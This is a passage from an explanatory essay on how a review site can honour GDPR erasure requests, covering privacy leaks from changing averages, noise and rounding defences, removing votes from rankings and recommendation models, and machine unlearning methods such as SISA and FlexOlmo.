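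If 100 ratings have a displayed mean of 4.3, their sum could be anywhere from 425 to 434, so removing one person's rating usually reveals nothing about it. But if the displayed mean rises to 4.4 when one person leaves, the deleted rating must have been three stars or lower, because removing a four or a five could not have raised the mean that far.

Researchers have recovered private facts about users of real websites from changes in the sites' public aggregate data. For *You Might Also Like* (2011), Calandrino, Kilzer and colleagues tracked public recommendations on Hunch, Last.fm, LibraryThing and Amazon over time. They started with a few items that they knew a person had bought, read or listened to. If another item rose in several of those items' "related items" lists at the same time, they inferred that the person had just added it to their history. On Hunch, which published the correlations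 between answers to its questions, they recovered a third of the test users' secret answers without an error. On LibraryThing, they could make 58 inferences per user with 50% accuracy, or six with 90% accuracy.

Those attacks detected additions, and each update of the lists combined hundreds or thousands of transactions. A café's ratings are much easier to attack when one of only ten is removed. *Techniques d'anonymisation tabulaire* (2020) describes the same danger for a hospital that publishes its list of patients every month. Someone who knows which patient arrived or left between two lists can compare them to find that patient's sensitive data.

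### When one person's erasure exposes another

Dana might accept the risk to her own rating in order to leave, but her departure can also expose someone who made no request. *Protecting the Undeleted in Machine Unlearning* (Cohen, Kohen and colleagues, 2026) shows this with a median. Suppose five customers spent €12, €15, €20, €28 and €40, and the site publishes the median, €20. The customer who spent €40 then asks for erasure. Four values remain, and if the site takes the lower of the two in the middle, the new median is €15. The site has now published a second customer's exact bill, and the customer who left could have caused this on purpose.

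The paper acknowledges that an exact median leaks information on its own, so it constructs a task that a controller can perform once with strong privacy but not repeatedly. Each answer covers one batch of questions about the dataset, and the number of dummy records determines which batch. An attacker who controls the dummy records deletes them one at a time. Each recalculation answers a new batch of questions about everyone else, until the attacker can reconstruct almost the entire dataset. The number of dummy records can be tiny compared with the number of people exposed.

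The task is contrived, and no review site would publish anything like it, but the proof matters for the choice of standard. Recomputing from the remaining data satisfies deletion as control, so that standard does not rule out such attacks. Sums are not vulnerable to them. Anyone who knows the old sum of 43 and Dana's rating can work out the new sum, so publishing 42 reveals nothing more about Priya or the other raters. The café's mean therefore poses a privacy risk only to the person who leaves.

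### Recomputing at once or in batches

Updating the mean at once ends Dana's influence soonest and gives other users a correct score. It also leaves her rating as the only difference between the old page and the new one. Immediate updates can also slow the system. Sun and colleagues cite tests in which deleting records in real time slowed the popular databases Redis and PostgreSQL by up to 20%.

If the site updates its scores once a week instead, other changes may hide Dana's rating. Suppose Priya, who gave four stars, leaves in the same week. The sum drops from 43 to 38, and the mean of the remaining eight ratings is 4.75. Someone comparing the scores can tell only that the two deleted ratings add up to 5, so Dana could have given one, two, three or four stars. New ratings in the same week would add more uncertainty.

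However, batching deletions does not guarantee that individual ratings stay private. If both people had given one star, the sum would have fallen by 2, which no other pair of ratings could produce. Priya can also subtract her own rating to find Dana's. Someone else trying to learn Dana's rating could open a few accounts, rate the café and then delete the accounts in the week she leaves. A quiet café may have no other changes to batch with hers before the one-month legal deadline.

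A partial clue about a person can matter in law, because the EDPB doesn't require certainty. Under its draft guidelines on anonymisation, a technique is effective if its result is close and reliable enough for someone to tell a person apart and treat them differently. Learning that a person gave between one and four stars hardly meets that test, while a 90% chance that they gave one star probably does.

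The timing of a recalculation can also reveal a deletion if the site recalculates only when somebody leaves. Chakraborty and colleagues suggest letting the system finish a deletion within a window instead of at an exact time, and adding dummy maintenance work so that real deletions are harder to spot. Recalculating every café's figures weekly would have much the same effect and is simpler to do.

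### Hiding small groups and rounding

Statistical offices have withheld figures about small groups since the 1960s, according to *Diffix-Birch* (2018), which describes a system for answering queries anonymously. Suppose the site shows a score only for cafés with at least ten ratings. When Dana leaves, the café has nine ratings and its score disappears, so nobody sees the 4.67.

Then a new customer gives the café five stars. It has ten ratings again, with a sum of 47, and the page shows 4.7. The count is the same as before Dana left but the sum is 4 higher, so the new rating must be four stars higher than Dana's. On a scale from one to five, the new rating must therefore be a five and Dana's must have been a one.

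A minimum group size also doesn't protect a person when two large groups differ only by that person. If the site publishes an exact sum for 5,000 ratings and then for 4,999, both groups pass any sensible threshold, and subtracting one sum from the other reveals the missing rating, just as it did with ten. *Diffix-Birch* traces the first published account of this weakness to the statistician Fellegi in 1972. Suppression still helps against simpler leaks, such as a café with a single rating, but it leaves new cafés without a score when they most need one.

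Rounding to the nearest half star would have protected Dana better. Both 4.3 and 4.67 become 4.5, so the displayed averages would be consistent with any rating she could have given. Visitors lose some detail, but a tenth of a star means little when only ten people have rated a café. The protection fails if removing a rating moves the mean across a rounding boundary, such as from 4.2 to 4.3. The site could check for this in advance and delay the change until more ratings arrive.

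### Adding noise

Differential privacy replaces these ad hoc defences with a limit that holds whatever the observer already knows. The usual method adds random noise from the Laplace distribution, which is symmetrical around zero and makes larger values rarer. The average size of the noise is the largest change one person can make to the result, divided by ε.

The answer to "how large a change?" depends on the kind of change. Ted, in *Differential privacy in practice (easy version)*, considers a customer who changes a rating on a scale from −10 to 10, which can move the sum by 20. On the café's scale, changing a rating moves the sum by at most 4. Erasure removes the rating altogether, which can lower the sum by up to 5. With ε = 1, the typical error in the sum is therefore 5 ÷ 1 = 5. Dividing by the number of ratings gives the error in the mean:

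| Number of ratings | Typical error at ε = 1 | Typical error at ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 stars | 5 stars |
| 100 | 0.05 stars | 0.5 stars |
| 1,000 | 0.005 stars | 0.05 stars |

An error of half a star is larger than the gap between Dana's café and its rival, and the error would exceed 1.5 stars about one time in twenty. Nobody would notice the noise for a café with a thousand ratings.

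The table assumes that the site publishes the exact number of ratings, which shows that someone has left. NIST's *Summation and Average Queries*, a guide from the US standards agency, instead divides a noisy sum by a noisy count. One person changes a count by at most 1, so counts need less noise than sums. But the sum and count have to share ε. If each gets half, the typical error is 10 in the sum and 2 in the count. With ten ratings, a noisy count of 8 would raise the mean to 43 ÷ 8, or 5.4 stars, even if the sum were exact. The site can cap that at 5, because processing a noisy result further doesn't weaken the privacy guarantee.

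Money is harder because it has no natural maximum. To publish the average bill, the site has to set a maximum, for example by counting every bill above €100 as €100. NIST recommends the lowest limit that alters very few values, since a higher limit adds needless noise and a lower one distorts the average. The site also has to limit how many entries each person contributes. If Dana could rate the café after each of four visits, the noise would have to be four times as large.

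Repeated publication is the main weakness. If the site publishes the same sum every week for a year, each time with fresh noise at ε = 1, the errors largely cancel out, and the average of the 52 figures is typically within about 1 of the true sum. *Averaging Attacks on Bounded Noise-based Disclosure Control Algorithms* (2019) describes this attack on systems that add −1, 0 or 1 to every answer. To keep the total ε at 1 over the year, the site would have to use ε = 1/52 for each release. The typical error in the sum would then be 260, which changes the average rating by about a quarter of a star even with a thousand ratings.

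A simple remedy is to reuse the same noise as long as the ratings stay the same. The UK's statistics office, the ONS, did something similar for its 2021 census, using the cell key method. Each record carries a random number, and the numbers of everyone in a group together determine the noise added to the group's count. The same group always gets the same noise, but a group that has lost a member may get different noise. In a typical census dataset, the method altered about 14% of the counts, each by a small amount. The ONS generally prefers this to withholding small counts, partly because readers cannot tell which counts were altered. The method addresses the risk that someone could learn about a person by comparing overlapping tables, though it isn't the same as differential privacy.

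Cohen and colleagues (2026) offer a method that adds less error but protects only the people who stay. The site adds noise to the sum once and subtracts each deleted rating exactly, so the error doesn't grow however many people leave. But if the noisy sum drops from 46 to 45 when Dana leaves, the change reveals her one star as plainly as before. Protecting the people who leave as well requires an error that grows slowly, in proportion to the logarithm of the number of deletions. That extra error is hard to avoid for erasure requests, because the people who leave are the ones who asked for privacy.

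### Figures already published

Suppose that in May, before Dana's request, the site published an annual report on the city's cafés that included the 4.3. If it now corrects the report, readers with both editions can do the subtraction. If it leaves the report as it is and updates the live page, anyone can compare the two figures without having saved an old page. Ratings that arrive in between make the comparison less exact, but a quiet café may get few. The site can best prevent this before publication, by leaving out cafés with few ratings or rounding to half a star.

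The GDPR's exception for statistical purposes gives the site limited help. To use it, the site must show that erasure would at least seriously impair the work, and it must have the safeguards that Article 89 requires. Under the GDPR's preamble, the results should also be aggregates that nobody uses to support decisions about a particular person. The live score fits the exception poorly because the site uses it to decide how prominently to list cafés, some of which have a single owner. The annual report fits better, but losing one rating out of thousands would rarely harm the work, so the exception would seldom justify keeping Dana's row in the spreadsheet behind the report.

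In the meantime, a landlord might have used the 4.3 to set the café's rent, or a researcher might have cited it. Deletion as control does not require undoing such reactions, and quietly replacing the figure would make them impossible to check. It is reasonable to keep the dated edition as a historical document, provided its figures no longer identify anyone, and to exclude Dana from the next one. But if the site still uses the May figures in its recommendations, it is using Dana's rating in the present and should recompute them.

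## Removing a person from rankings and recommendations

When the site recomputes the café's mean rating without Dana's, the mean rises from 4.3 to 4.67 and the café overtakes its rival, which has 4.5. Dana's request therefore changes the ranking of two businesses that were not involved in it.

### Who gains and who loses

The café's owner will probably gain customers, and the rival's owner will probably lose some. Visitors lose a warning about cold eggs. The average rating also becomes misleading if unhappy customers erase their accounts more often than happy ones. Suppose 80 people give a café five stars and 20 give it one, for a mean of 4.2. If half of the unhappy raters and a tenth of the happy ones later erase their accounts, 72 five-star ratings and 10 one-star ratings remain. The mean rises to about 4.5, although the café has not improved.

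The rival's owner has little ground to object. Article 17 doesn't give third parties a say in an erasure request, and none of its exceptions protects a business's place in a ranking. If one person owns the rival, its position may be that owner's personal data, and the owner could insist that it be accurate. But the rival's rating is still 4.5 and the café's is now higher, so second place is accurate. The owner would have a better complaint if Dana had also given the rival one star and the site had recomputed only the café's rating.

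Visitors could appeal to the exception for freedom of expression and information, but it would be hard to apply to a single star rating among ten. A site with the only report of food poisoning at a café would have a stronger case for keeping that report.

### What platforms do with the votes of people who leave

Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, gives users reputation points when others vote for their posts. When someone deletes their account, Stack Exchange generally removes the votes they cast, according to a reply in *is there any way to tell which questions a deleted user effected*. It first reviews some accounts with large voting histories and sometimes keeps their votes. The deleted user's posts mostly stay unless the account belonged to a spammer, according to answers in *What happens to a question when a user is deleted*.

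Other users notice when a deleted user's votes are removed. One commenter in *Don't throw away all votes when a user is deleted* lost 255 points in March 2014 on Stack Exchange's beer site, where the top members had only about 1,300. Stack Exchange shows affected users the total they lost but not which posts lost votes. People may know who has just left, so a list of posts would reveal how that person voted. It is harder for the review site to give a similar notice without revealing the deleted person's rating, because a café has only one score and its owner can compare it before and after the removal.

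The exception for heavy voters protects other users from sudden losses, but it is hard to reconcile with the right to erasure. The people who cast the most votes have the most influence to remove, and the GDPR has no exception for disruption to others.

Another approach keeps the contribution and removes the name. Stack Overflow's *User management frequently asked questions* describes two ways to delete someone from the private version of its software that it sells to companies. An administrator can delete the user's content too, or keep it under a placeholder such as "User123". The company adds that deleting an account does not start a GDPR request, which the user has to send separately. If the review site used a placeholder, Dana's one-star rating would still count. If it used the same placeholder for all of Dana's ratings, they would also be open to the matching attack that worked on Netflix's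 data.

A site could go further and never let anyone withdraw a vote. Such a rule cannot override a valid erasure request.

| Policy, if the review site adopted it | Café's mean after Dana leaves | What it preserves |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the votes | 4.67 | A score that reflects only current users |
| Keep the votes of very active users | 4.3 if Dana was one, otherwise 4.67 | Other people's standing |
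| Keep the votes under a placeholder | 4.3 | The score and the discussion around it |
| Never let anyone withdraw a vote | 4.3 | The score, along with the link to Dana |

Removing votes can also fail without anyone noticing. In *Deleted User's Reactions stay*, a thread about the forum software Discourse, an administrator deleted a user who had reacted to more than 800 posts, but the reactions remained. When another member tried to reproduce the problem, the reactions disappeared with the test account but came back when the tester added a new like. A site should therefore check a score both straight after the deletion and after the next vote arrives.

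### How one rating reaches other people's recommendations

Dana's rating affects one place in the ranking, but a recommendation model can spread its influence to users and cafés that have no direct connection to Dana. Many such models use matrix factorisation, which gives every user and every café a short list of numbers, called a vector, and multiplies them to predict ratings. In the simplest version each vector is a single number:

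predicted stars = 3 + user's number × café's number.

Suppose a small café has three ratings. The training procedure sets the café's number to minimize the squared error between the predictions and those ratings. If it holds the users' numbers fixed, the café's number is the total of the fourth column below divided by the total of the fifth.

| Rater | User's number | Stars above 3 | User's number × stars above 3 | User's number squared |
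|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dana, 1 star | 1 | −2 | −2 | 1 |
| Priya, 4 stars | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Sam, 5 stars | 2 | 2 | 4 | 4 |

With Dana, the café's number is 3 ÷ 6 = 0.5. Without Dana, it is 5 ÷ 5 = 1. Lee has never been to the café and has the number 1, so the model's prediction for Lee rises from 3.5 stars to 4. Omar has opposite tastes and the number −1, so the prediction for Omar falls from 2.5 to 2. Erasing a bad rating has made the site recommend the café more strongly to Lee and less strongly to Omar.

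The training procedure then holds the cafés' numbers fixed and adjusts the users'. Sam also gave four stars to a bakery whose number is 1. Sam's new number is (0.5 × 2 + 1 × 1) ÷ (0.5² + 1²) = 1.6 with Dana's rating in the data, and (1 × 2 + 1 × 1) ÷ (1² + 1²) = 1.5 without it. If a noodle bar also has the number 1, removing Dana's rating lowers Sam's predicted rating for it from 4.6 to 4.5, even though Dana never rated it.

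Training repeats these two steps many times, so Dana can have a small influence on everyone linked to her through a chain of shared ratings. In a real model with millions of ratings, most of these changes are far too small to alter what anyone sees.

### A public model in which every rater counts

X, formerly Twitter, publishes the data and code of a similar model. In its Community Notes system, volunteers write short notes under misleading posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful (1), somewhat helpful (0.5) or not helpful (0). Selvam, Baxter and colleagues (2026), in *Gaming Consensus*, give the core formula:

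predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u × f_n.

Here μ is the average rating, i_u measures how generous the rater is, and f_u and f_n represent the viewpoints of the rater and the note. The remaining term, i_n, is the note's score, which is high when people with different viewpoints all find the note helpful. X shows the note to the public only if i_n passes a threshold, typically 0.40, and the note passes some other checks.

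In such a model, removing a rating can move a score in an unexpected direction. Suppose two raters with viewpoints of −0.5 and −0.4 both rate a note 1. A straight line through those points is flat, so the note's score at the neutral viewpoint, 0, is 1. A third rater, at −1, then rates the note 0. The best-fitting line now slopes upwards and reaches about 1.8 at the neutral viewpoint, so the negative rating has raised the note's score. Erasing that rating lowers the score back to 1. This calculation ignores the real model's other terms and the penalties that keep its numbers small, but Selvam and colleagues show that the same thing can occasionally happen there.

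In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) tested the effect of what amounts to a mass erasure. From a dataset of 184 million ratings by about 1.3 million people, they deleted everything the most active raters had contributed, then reran X's published algorithm. Without the top ten raters, about 3% of the notes on public display (4,587 of 152,565) lost that status. When they removed 10,000 raters, about 0.8% of the total, only 69% of the notes with the status "not helpful" in either the original run or the new one had it in both.

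These raters were exceptionally active, so an ordinary user's departure would change far less. The effect of a real departure also depends on a lock that X uses in production to fix the status of notes older than two weeks, which Nudo and colleagues had to switch off. *Download Data*, documentation from when Community Notes was called Birdwatch, states that deleted notes and ratings disappear from later data releases. The status history of each scored note remains, with a hashed identifier for its author. According to Community Notes' *Open-source code*, X reruns the scoring as often as possible on the latest data.

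Together, these rules suggest that a deleted rating soon stops affecting new notes but leaves the status of old ones unchanged. Locking the status saves computation and keeps results stable, but it also preserves the rater's influence after the rating is deleted, as happens when a site never recomputes a café ranking.

### Unlearning in recommendation models

The most reliable way to remove Dana from a recommendation model is to delete Dana's ratings and retrain the model from scratch. For *ERASE*, Lubitzsch, de Rijke and Schelter (2026) interviewed senior team leaders at European companies whose recommendation systems have millions of users. These companies retrain their models every week or month, so a deletion takes effect only after the next scheduled retraining, which can take up to a day. A weekly schedule fits within the GDPR's one-month deadline, but a monthly one can miss it if a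 request arrives just after training has begun.

Recommendation unlearning tries to get the same result faster. In the one-number example, the site can subtract Dana's contributions from the two totals, which changes 3 ÷ 6 to 5 ÷ 5. It then has to repeat the training steps until the other numbers stop changing. *Obliviate* (2026) cites exact methods for matrix factorisation and for models that look up similar users or items. Models with many layers can't be reduced to a few totals, so they need other methods.

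Early methods divided the training data into parts, so that erasing a person required retraining only on the part that contained their data. This causes problems for recommendations, which depend on finding people with similar tastes, because those people may end up in different parts. RecEraser (2022) balances the parts and learns how to combine their results to limit this problem. Lubitzsch and colleagues left such methods out of their benchmark because the running time still grows with the size of the training data.

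Most newer methods are approximate. Many use influence functions to estimate how the parameters would have differed without certain records, then shift the parameters by that amount. *Learning to Fast Unrank in Collaborative Filtering Recommendation* (2025) compares its method with several of these on film ratings from MovieLens and data from Yelp and Amazon. One of those methods, IFRU (2024), estimates both the direct effect of the deleted records and the spillover onto other users' results. Other methods, including *LEGO* (2025), remove attributes such as gender from users' vectors without removing the users. That could help someone who wants to stay on the site but objects to what it has inferred about them.

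Researchers disagree about how to measure what remains after deletion. *Explain, Then Forget* (2026) removes a random 10% of the training interactions from two MovieLens datasets and one from Netflix. It then tests the model with membership inference and counts an accuracy near 0.5, which is no better than chance, as successful forgetting. Lubitzsch and colleagues object that such a result proves little, since a stronger attack might succeed. They also consider deleting even 5% at once unrealistic, because real requests arrive steadily and in small numbers. Deleting random interactions is also a poor test of a request like Dana's, which would cover her whole history.

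The benchmark by Lubitzsch and colleagues tests seven unlearning methods on nine datasets and nine models, with small requests arriving one after another. In one scenario, people ask the system to forget their purchases from a sensitive category, such as alcohol for someone with an addiction. The benchmark measures how many of them still see such products among their top suggestions, compared with a model retrained without those purchases. If 10 out of 100 people still see alcohol after retraining and 13 after unlearning, the method is three percentage points worse. Even the retrained model may suggest alcohol because similar shoppers buy it, so a person who needs to avoid it also needs a filter.

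The benchmark measures accuracy by comparing how well the unlearned and retrained models rank suggestions. Approximate unlearning matched retraining in some settings, but its reliability varied widely between datasets and models. General-purpose methods showed weaknesses under repeated requests, especially on models that process a user's actions as a sequence. Methods designed for recommendations were more dependable.

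Speed is the main reason to accept an approximation, and Lubitzsch and colleagues think unlearning should be at least a thousand times faster than retraining. That would cut a day of retraining to about a minute and a half. The methods in an earlier benchmark were only about ten times faster, so each request would take more than two hours. A review site that already retrains every week gains little from approximate unlearning. It can delete Dana's own vector at once, since that is a profile of Dana, and leave Dana's ratings out of the next run, which has to start from fresh parameters rather than last week's model.

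### Choices that followed the old ranking

Even a model trained from scratch can carry some of Dana's influence, because the ranking affected what other people did. Suppose 100 newcomers see the rival ranked above the café. Sixty try the rival and 40 try the café, and one in five leaves a rating, so the rival gets 12 new ratings and the café gets 8. If Dana had never rated the café, it would have ranked first and the numbers would have been reversed. A model that treats the number of ratings as a sign of popularity will keep favouring the rival after Dana's row is deleted.

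*CAFÉ* (2025) measures a similar effect with columns of data instead of people. It retrains models without a chosen column and checks how much of that column's influence still reaches the predictions through other columns that depend on it. On two standard test networks, Insurance and ALARM, 84% and 93% of the influence survived. Retraining can therefore remove a direct influence and leave most of an indirect one, though these figures don't predict how much of one café rating's influence would survive. To create a comparison with no influence, the experiment also removed every later variable. To do the same, the review site would have to discard everything that anyone did after Dana's rating.

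Feedback can also weaken an early influence. Selvam and colleagues point out that a note on public display attracts new ratings, which can make a poor note lose its status. A café ranked first by mistake may likewise attract customers who rate it badly. But a café wrongly ranked second gets fewer ratings that could correct its position.

The site can correct for much of this without tracing anything to Dana. If 60% of newcomers try whichever café is listed first, the site can divide each café's new ratings by the share of visitors its position brought. That gives 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20 for the rival and 8 ÷ 0.4 = 20 for the café, so they are equally popular. The site can measure the 60% by swapping the order of the two cafés for a random sample of visitors. This method corrects for the effect of a café's position whatever caused that position, including chance and fake reviews, and it deletes nobody's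 rating.

### Erasure as a tactic

People can also use erasure to change scores on purpose. In Community Notes, for example, X fully counts contributors' ratings only if their own notes have a good enough record. One measure of that record, according to Community Notes' *Contributor helpfulness scores*, is the share of an author's notes that reached "helpful" minus five times the share that reached "not helpful". The result must be at least zero.

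An author with ten scored notes, five rated helpful and two rated not helpful, has a score of 0.5 − 5 × 0.2 = −0.5. If deleted notes stopped counting, the author could raise the score to 5 ÷ 8, or about 0.63, by deleting the two rated not helpful. X therefore still counts the labels on notes deleted after 19 May 2022. Counting them is reasonable while the author keeps contributing, but X has much less reason to keep the labels once the author has left for good.

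A person could also delete an account, return under a new name and vote for the same things again. An answer in *User was removed why does it affect me* gives this as a reason to remove the old votes, and adds that someone might vote twice in good faith after forgetting their earlier votes. Removing the old votes also means the site doesn't need to keep an identifier for Dana just to prevent double voting.

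Fake reviews are a more serious problem. Suppose the café's owner pays for 20 five-star ratings, which raise the original mean from 4.3 to 143 ÷ 30, or about 4.8. When the site starts to investigate, all 20 accounts request erasure. If the site keeps their ratings under placeholders, the fraud succeeds. If it deletes everything, the mean returns to 4.3, but the rival's owner loses the evidence needed to sue. The exception for legal claims could allow the site to remove the ratings from the score immediately and keep the relevant records in a restricted file until the dispute ends. The site has to check whether the exception applies before its deletion script runs.

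Public archives have the same weakness. *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X* (2025), which presents four years of data on the system, notes that the dataset lacks everything people deleted before its compilers downloaded it. Researchers looking for past manipulation may therefore find the most revealing accounts missing.

A group of accounts that joins and later leaves has no lasting direct effect on a plain average once the site recomputes it. Locked results are more vulnerable, because accounts that vote before the lock and leave afterwards can change them permanently. Selvam and colleagues found that a few coordinated ratings could change the status of some notes on X. X has since added a check that recalculates scores using only ratings it had asked contributors to give. A review site could also reopen a locked result when many of the accounts behind it disappear at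 once.

### Whose influence it is

One argument for removing all of Dana's influence is that if the company deletes only the row, it keeps most of what it gained. The site collected Dana's rating, used it to steer customers and may have earned money from their visits. Indirect influence can also be larger than direct influence, as the experiment with columns shows, so a rule that covers only direct influence might leave most of the effect in place.

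The later ratings, however, belong to other people. Priya gave four stars after eating at the café, even if Dana's review had lowered Priya's expectations. Changing that rating to five would attribute to Priya an opinion Priya never gave, and deleting it would remove something Priya chose to publish. Nobody can be confident about which visitors would have gone elsewhere. Under the standard of control over future use, the site therefore recomputes its own results and leaves other users' contributions unchanged.

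The dispute is harder when it concerns Dana's own vote, because people disagree about what a vote is for. In *Remove inactive account votes*, a thread on a privacy forum, one member defended the votes of people who rarely log in, saying their input is still valuable. Another thought the real problem was votes left behind by deleted or anonymised users. If a score is meant to poll current members, Dana's vote should be removed when Dana leaves. But if the score is meant to record what customers experienced, removing the vote makes it less accurate, because Dana did wait forty minutes. The right to erasure favours removing whatever still counts as Dana's personal data, regardless of what the score was meant to measure.

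The harm that Dana's rating did to the café is a separate matter. The owner has no obvious claim to the customers who went elsewhere if the rating was honest, but may deserve compensation or a period of extra prominence if it was one of a hundred fakes. That claim would be against the site or the people behind the fakes, and it would not depend on whether any of them had asked for erasure.

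## Removing a person from a trained model

The review site can leave Dana's ratings out of the next weekly training run of its recommendation model. Removing her data is harder when a model takes weeks to train. Suppose the site has also trained such a model, a language model, on its users' reviews so that its assistant writes about food the way they do. The methods for removing Dana range from training a new model to making the old one less likely to repeat certain text. The site's options depend largely on choices it made before training.

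### Why there is no single place to delete

Training changes a model's parameters in many small steps. At each step, the training program measures the error in the model's predictions for a few records and adjusts the parameters to reduce that error.

A model with one parameter shows why the site can't simply undo Dana's step. Suppose the parameter is the predicted rating for a café. It starts at 3, and each step moves it halfway to the next rating.

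| Step | Prediction with Dana | Prediction without Dana |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 3 | 3 |
| Priya, 4 stars | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Dana, 1 star | 2.25 | (no step) |
| Sam, 5 stars | 3.625 | 4.25 |

Dana's step lowered the prediction by 1.25. If the site had stored that change and now added it back to the final 3.625, it would get 4.875 instead of the correct 4.25. The result is too high because Sam's step started from a lower point after Dana's, so it moved the prediction further up and cancelled half of Dana's effect. In this toy model the site could work out the right correction, 0.625. A neural network has millions or billions of parameters that affect one another, and nobody has an efficient formula for how one record changed every later step. *AI-Complex Algorithms and effective Data Protection Supervision*, Shrishak's expert report for the EDPB, describes a method that stores parameter updates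 and later undoes them, and classes it as approximate.

The order of the records also affects the model. If Sam comes first and Priya last, the model with Dana ends at 3.25 instead of 3.625. Training programs usually shuffle the records at random, so the same data can produce different models. *Machine Unlearning* (Bourtoule, Chandrasekaran and colleagues, 2019) therefore requires an unlearning procedure to produce each possible model with the same probability as training without the person's data would. Without Dana, the toy model ends at 4.25 or 4, depending on the order, so an exact method has to give each result half the time.

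### Retraining from scratch

The most reliable method is to delete the person's records and train a new model on the rest. According to Shrishak, this works well for small models if the developer still has the training data.

Removing a person from a trained model is easy to do incompletely, because a developer may reuse something computed from the old data. Suppose a site sorts cafés into groups before training, using data that includes Dana's. Tavory, Gade and colleagues (2026) point out in *Exact Unlearning via Quantized Sufficient Statistics* that removing one record and regrouping can change the group of every other record. The old groups therefore depend on Dana's data, so the site has to recompute them too.

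The main obstacle to retraining a model without a person's data is the computing time it takes. In *FlexOlmo*, Shi, Bhagia and colleagues (2025) trained a language model with 7 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, on 512 processors for three days. A company with the same equipment and 200 erasure requests a year would need 600 days of training to handle each request separately, or 36 days if it retrained once a month for all the requests that had come in.

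Lawyers disagree about whether a person can demand removal from a trained model. Graßhoff and colleagues cite an argument by Juliussen and others that Article 17 supports a request for full retraining, because no other method has a proven guarantee. That premise is too strong, since some methods give the same guarantee with less work if the developer plans for them. The French regulator holds that a controller may in principle refuse such a request because of the cost.

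### Training in partitions

The best known of these is SISA, which Bourtoule and colleagues introduced in 2019 and published in its final form in 2021. The name stands for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated. On the review site it would work like this:

1. The site divides its users at random into 20 partitions, so that all of Dana's records are in one of them.
2. It trains a separate model on each partition. The models exchange nothing during training.
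3. Within each partition, it adds the records in slices and saves a copy of the parameters before each new slice.
4. To make a prediction, it asks all 20 models and takes a majority vote or an average.
5. When Dana leaves, it returns to the copy from just before Dana's slice and repeats the training from there without Dana's records.

One deletion affects 5% of the data. With 50 slices, the average retraining needed falls to about 3.4% of a full run. Slicing saves only a third because each stage also trains on all the earlier slices, so the stages the site has to repeat are the longest ones.

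The advantage shrinks when requests arrive together. If there are S partitions and K people leave at random, the expected number of affected partitions is

S × (1 − (1 − 1/S)^K).

| People leaving at once | Partitions affected, out of 20 | Share of the data to retrain on |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 60 | 19.1 | 95% |

Bourtoule and colleagues likewise found no time savings beyond about three requests per partition. The calculation also shows why the site should partition by user. If it scattered 30 of Dana's ratings at random, Dana's request alone would affect about 16 of the 20 partitions.

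*Modeling Deletion Requests in Machine Unlearning* (2026) stresses that real deletion requests aren't random. Members of a guild might vote to leave together, or people might react to what earlier deletions did to the model. A site that can predict who will leave could put those users' data in a few small partitions and retrain only those. Bourtoule and colleagues warn that this may make predictions less fair. If a model works badly for some group, its members have more reason to leave, and the site would isolate the data it needs to serve them better.

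Each model is trained on only a twentieth of the data, so accuracy can suffer. In experiments with 20 partitions and 50 slices, SISA handled 8 requests on a dataset of shopping records 4.63 times as fast as retraining, and 18 requests on photographs of house numbers 2.45 times as fast. Accuracy fell by less than two percentage points in both cases. On ImageNet, a much harder set of images in 1,000 categories, SISA was only 1.36 times as fast for 39 requests, and top-five accuracy, the share of images with the right answer among the model's top five guesses, fell by 19 points. Starting from a network already trained on public data reduced the drop in accuracy. In a test with ten partitions, the gap in top-five accuracy was less than one point.

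Tavory and colleagues, who work at Meta, avoid retraining for most requests. Their system trains a basic model on a small random sample, typically at most 1% of the data, and then freezes it. It sorts all records into bins of similar cases and stores the number of the basic model's errors in each bin and their sum. Suppose the basic model predicts 4 stars for the café, and the errors for its ten ratings add up to 3. The system then adds 3 ÷ 10 to the prediction, making it 4.3. Dana's error was 1 − 4 = −3. Subtracting it leaves a total of 6 over nine ratings, so the prediction becomes 4.67, exactly as if the site had refilled the bin without Dana. The site has to rebuild the model only if Dana was in the small sample.

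On 11 of 15 datasets, one version of this system came within two percentage points of SISA's accuracy. On tasks with few categories, it was 4 to 483 times as fast, including the time spent on occasional rebuilds. But that version deletes only a record's label. In Dana's case, it would remove the one-star rating but leave the influence of the review's text on the bins, which is not enough for someone who wants everything erased. The stricter version removes both but is less accurate.

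### Models with removable parts

A vote among 20 separate models is unattractive for language models because they gain too much from learning across all their data. FlexOlmo is a compromise that uses a mixture of experts, a model whose layers contain several alternative blocks, called experts, and a router that selects which of them process each piece of text. Shi and colleagues first trained a model on public data and froze it. They then trained seven more experts alongside the frozen model, each on its own dataset, such as news, computer code or Reddit posts. No expert was trained on another's data, so deleting an expert and its entry in the router removes that dataset's influence.

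When Shi and colleagues removed the news expert from the combined model, the model became worse at writing news and stayed about the same at unrelated tasks. The combined model averaged 52.4 across 31 tests, compared with 42.4 for the public model alone. In a smaller comparison, it scored 47.8, while a model trained on all the data at once scored 46.3 with the same amount of computation and 51.5 with twice as much.

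The FlexOlmo paper also tested how much training text someone could recover by giving models the openings of 10,000 mathematical documents. A single model trained on those documents reproduced 1.6% of them almost word for word, and FlexOlmo with its mathematics expert reproduced 0.7%. The public model, which was not trained on the documents, reproduced 0.1%, apparently because some openings have only one likely continuation. A close match therefore does not prove that a text was in the training data.

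However, the developer can only remove a whole dataset without retraining, and Dana is one person in it. If Dana's review is in the Reddit expert's data, the developer has to retrain that expert on 50 billion tokens (words or parts of words), a twentieth of the number used to train the public model. If the review is in the public data, the developer has to retrain everything, because each expert was trained to work with the frozen public model. Smaller experts might let developers remove smaller datasets. *FlexMoRE* (2026) compresses FlexOlmo's experts and matches or improves on FlexOlmo's results on most tests with a third of the memory.

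*Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan, 2026) describes a way to train models so that they can unlearn single documents. In the version trained on Wikipedia, each layer has 500 neurons that every text uses and 8,000 "sinks", and each article uses its own random set of 100 sinks. Facts that appear in only one article tend to be stored in its sinks, where other texts interfere less, while facts that many articles repeat tend to be stored in the shared neurons. To unlearn an article, the operator stops activating its sinks.

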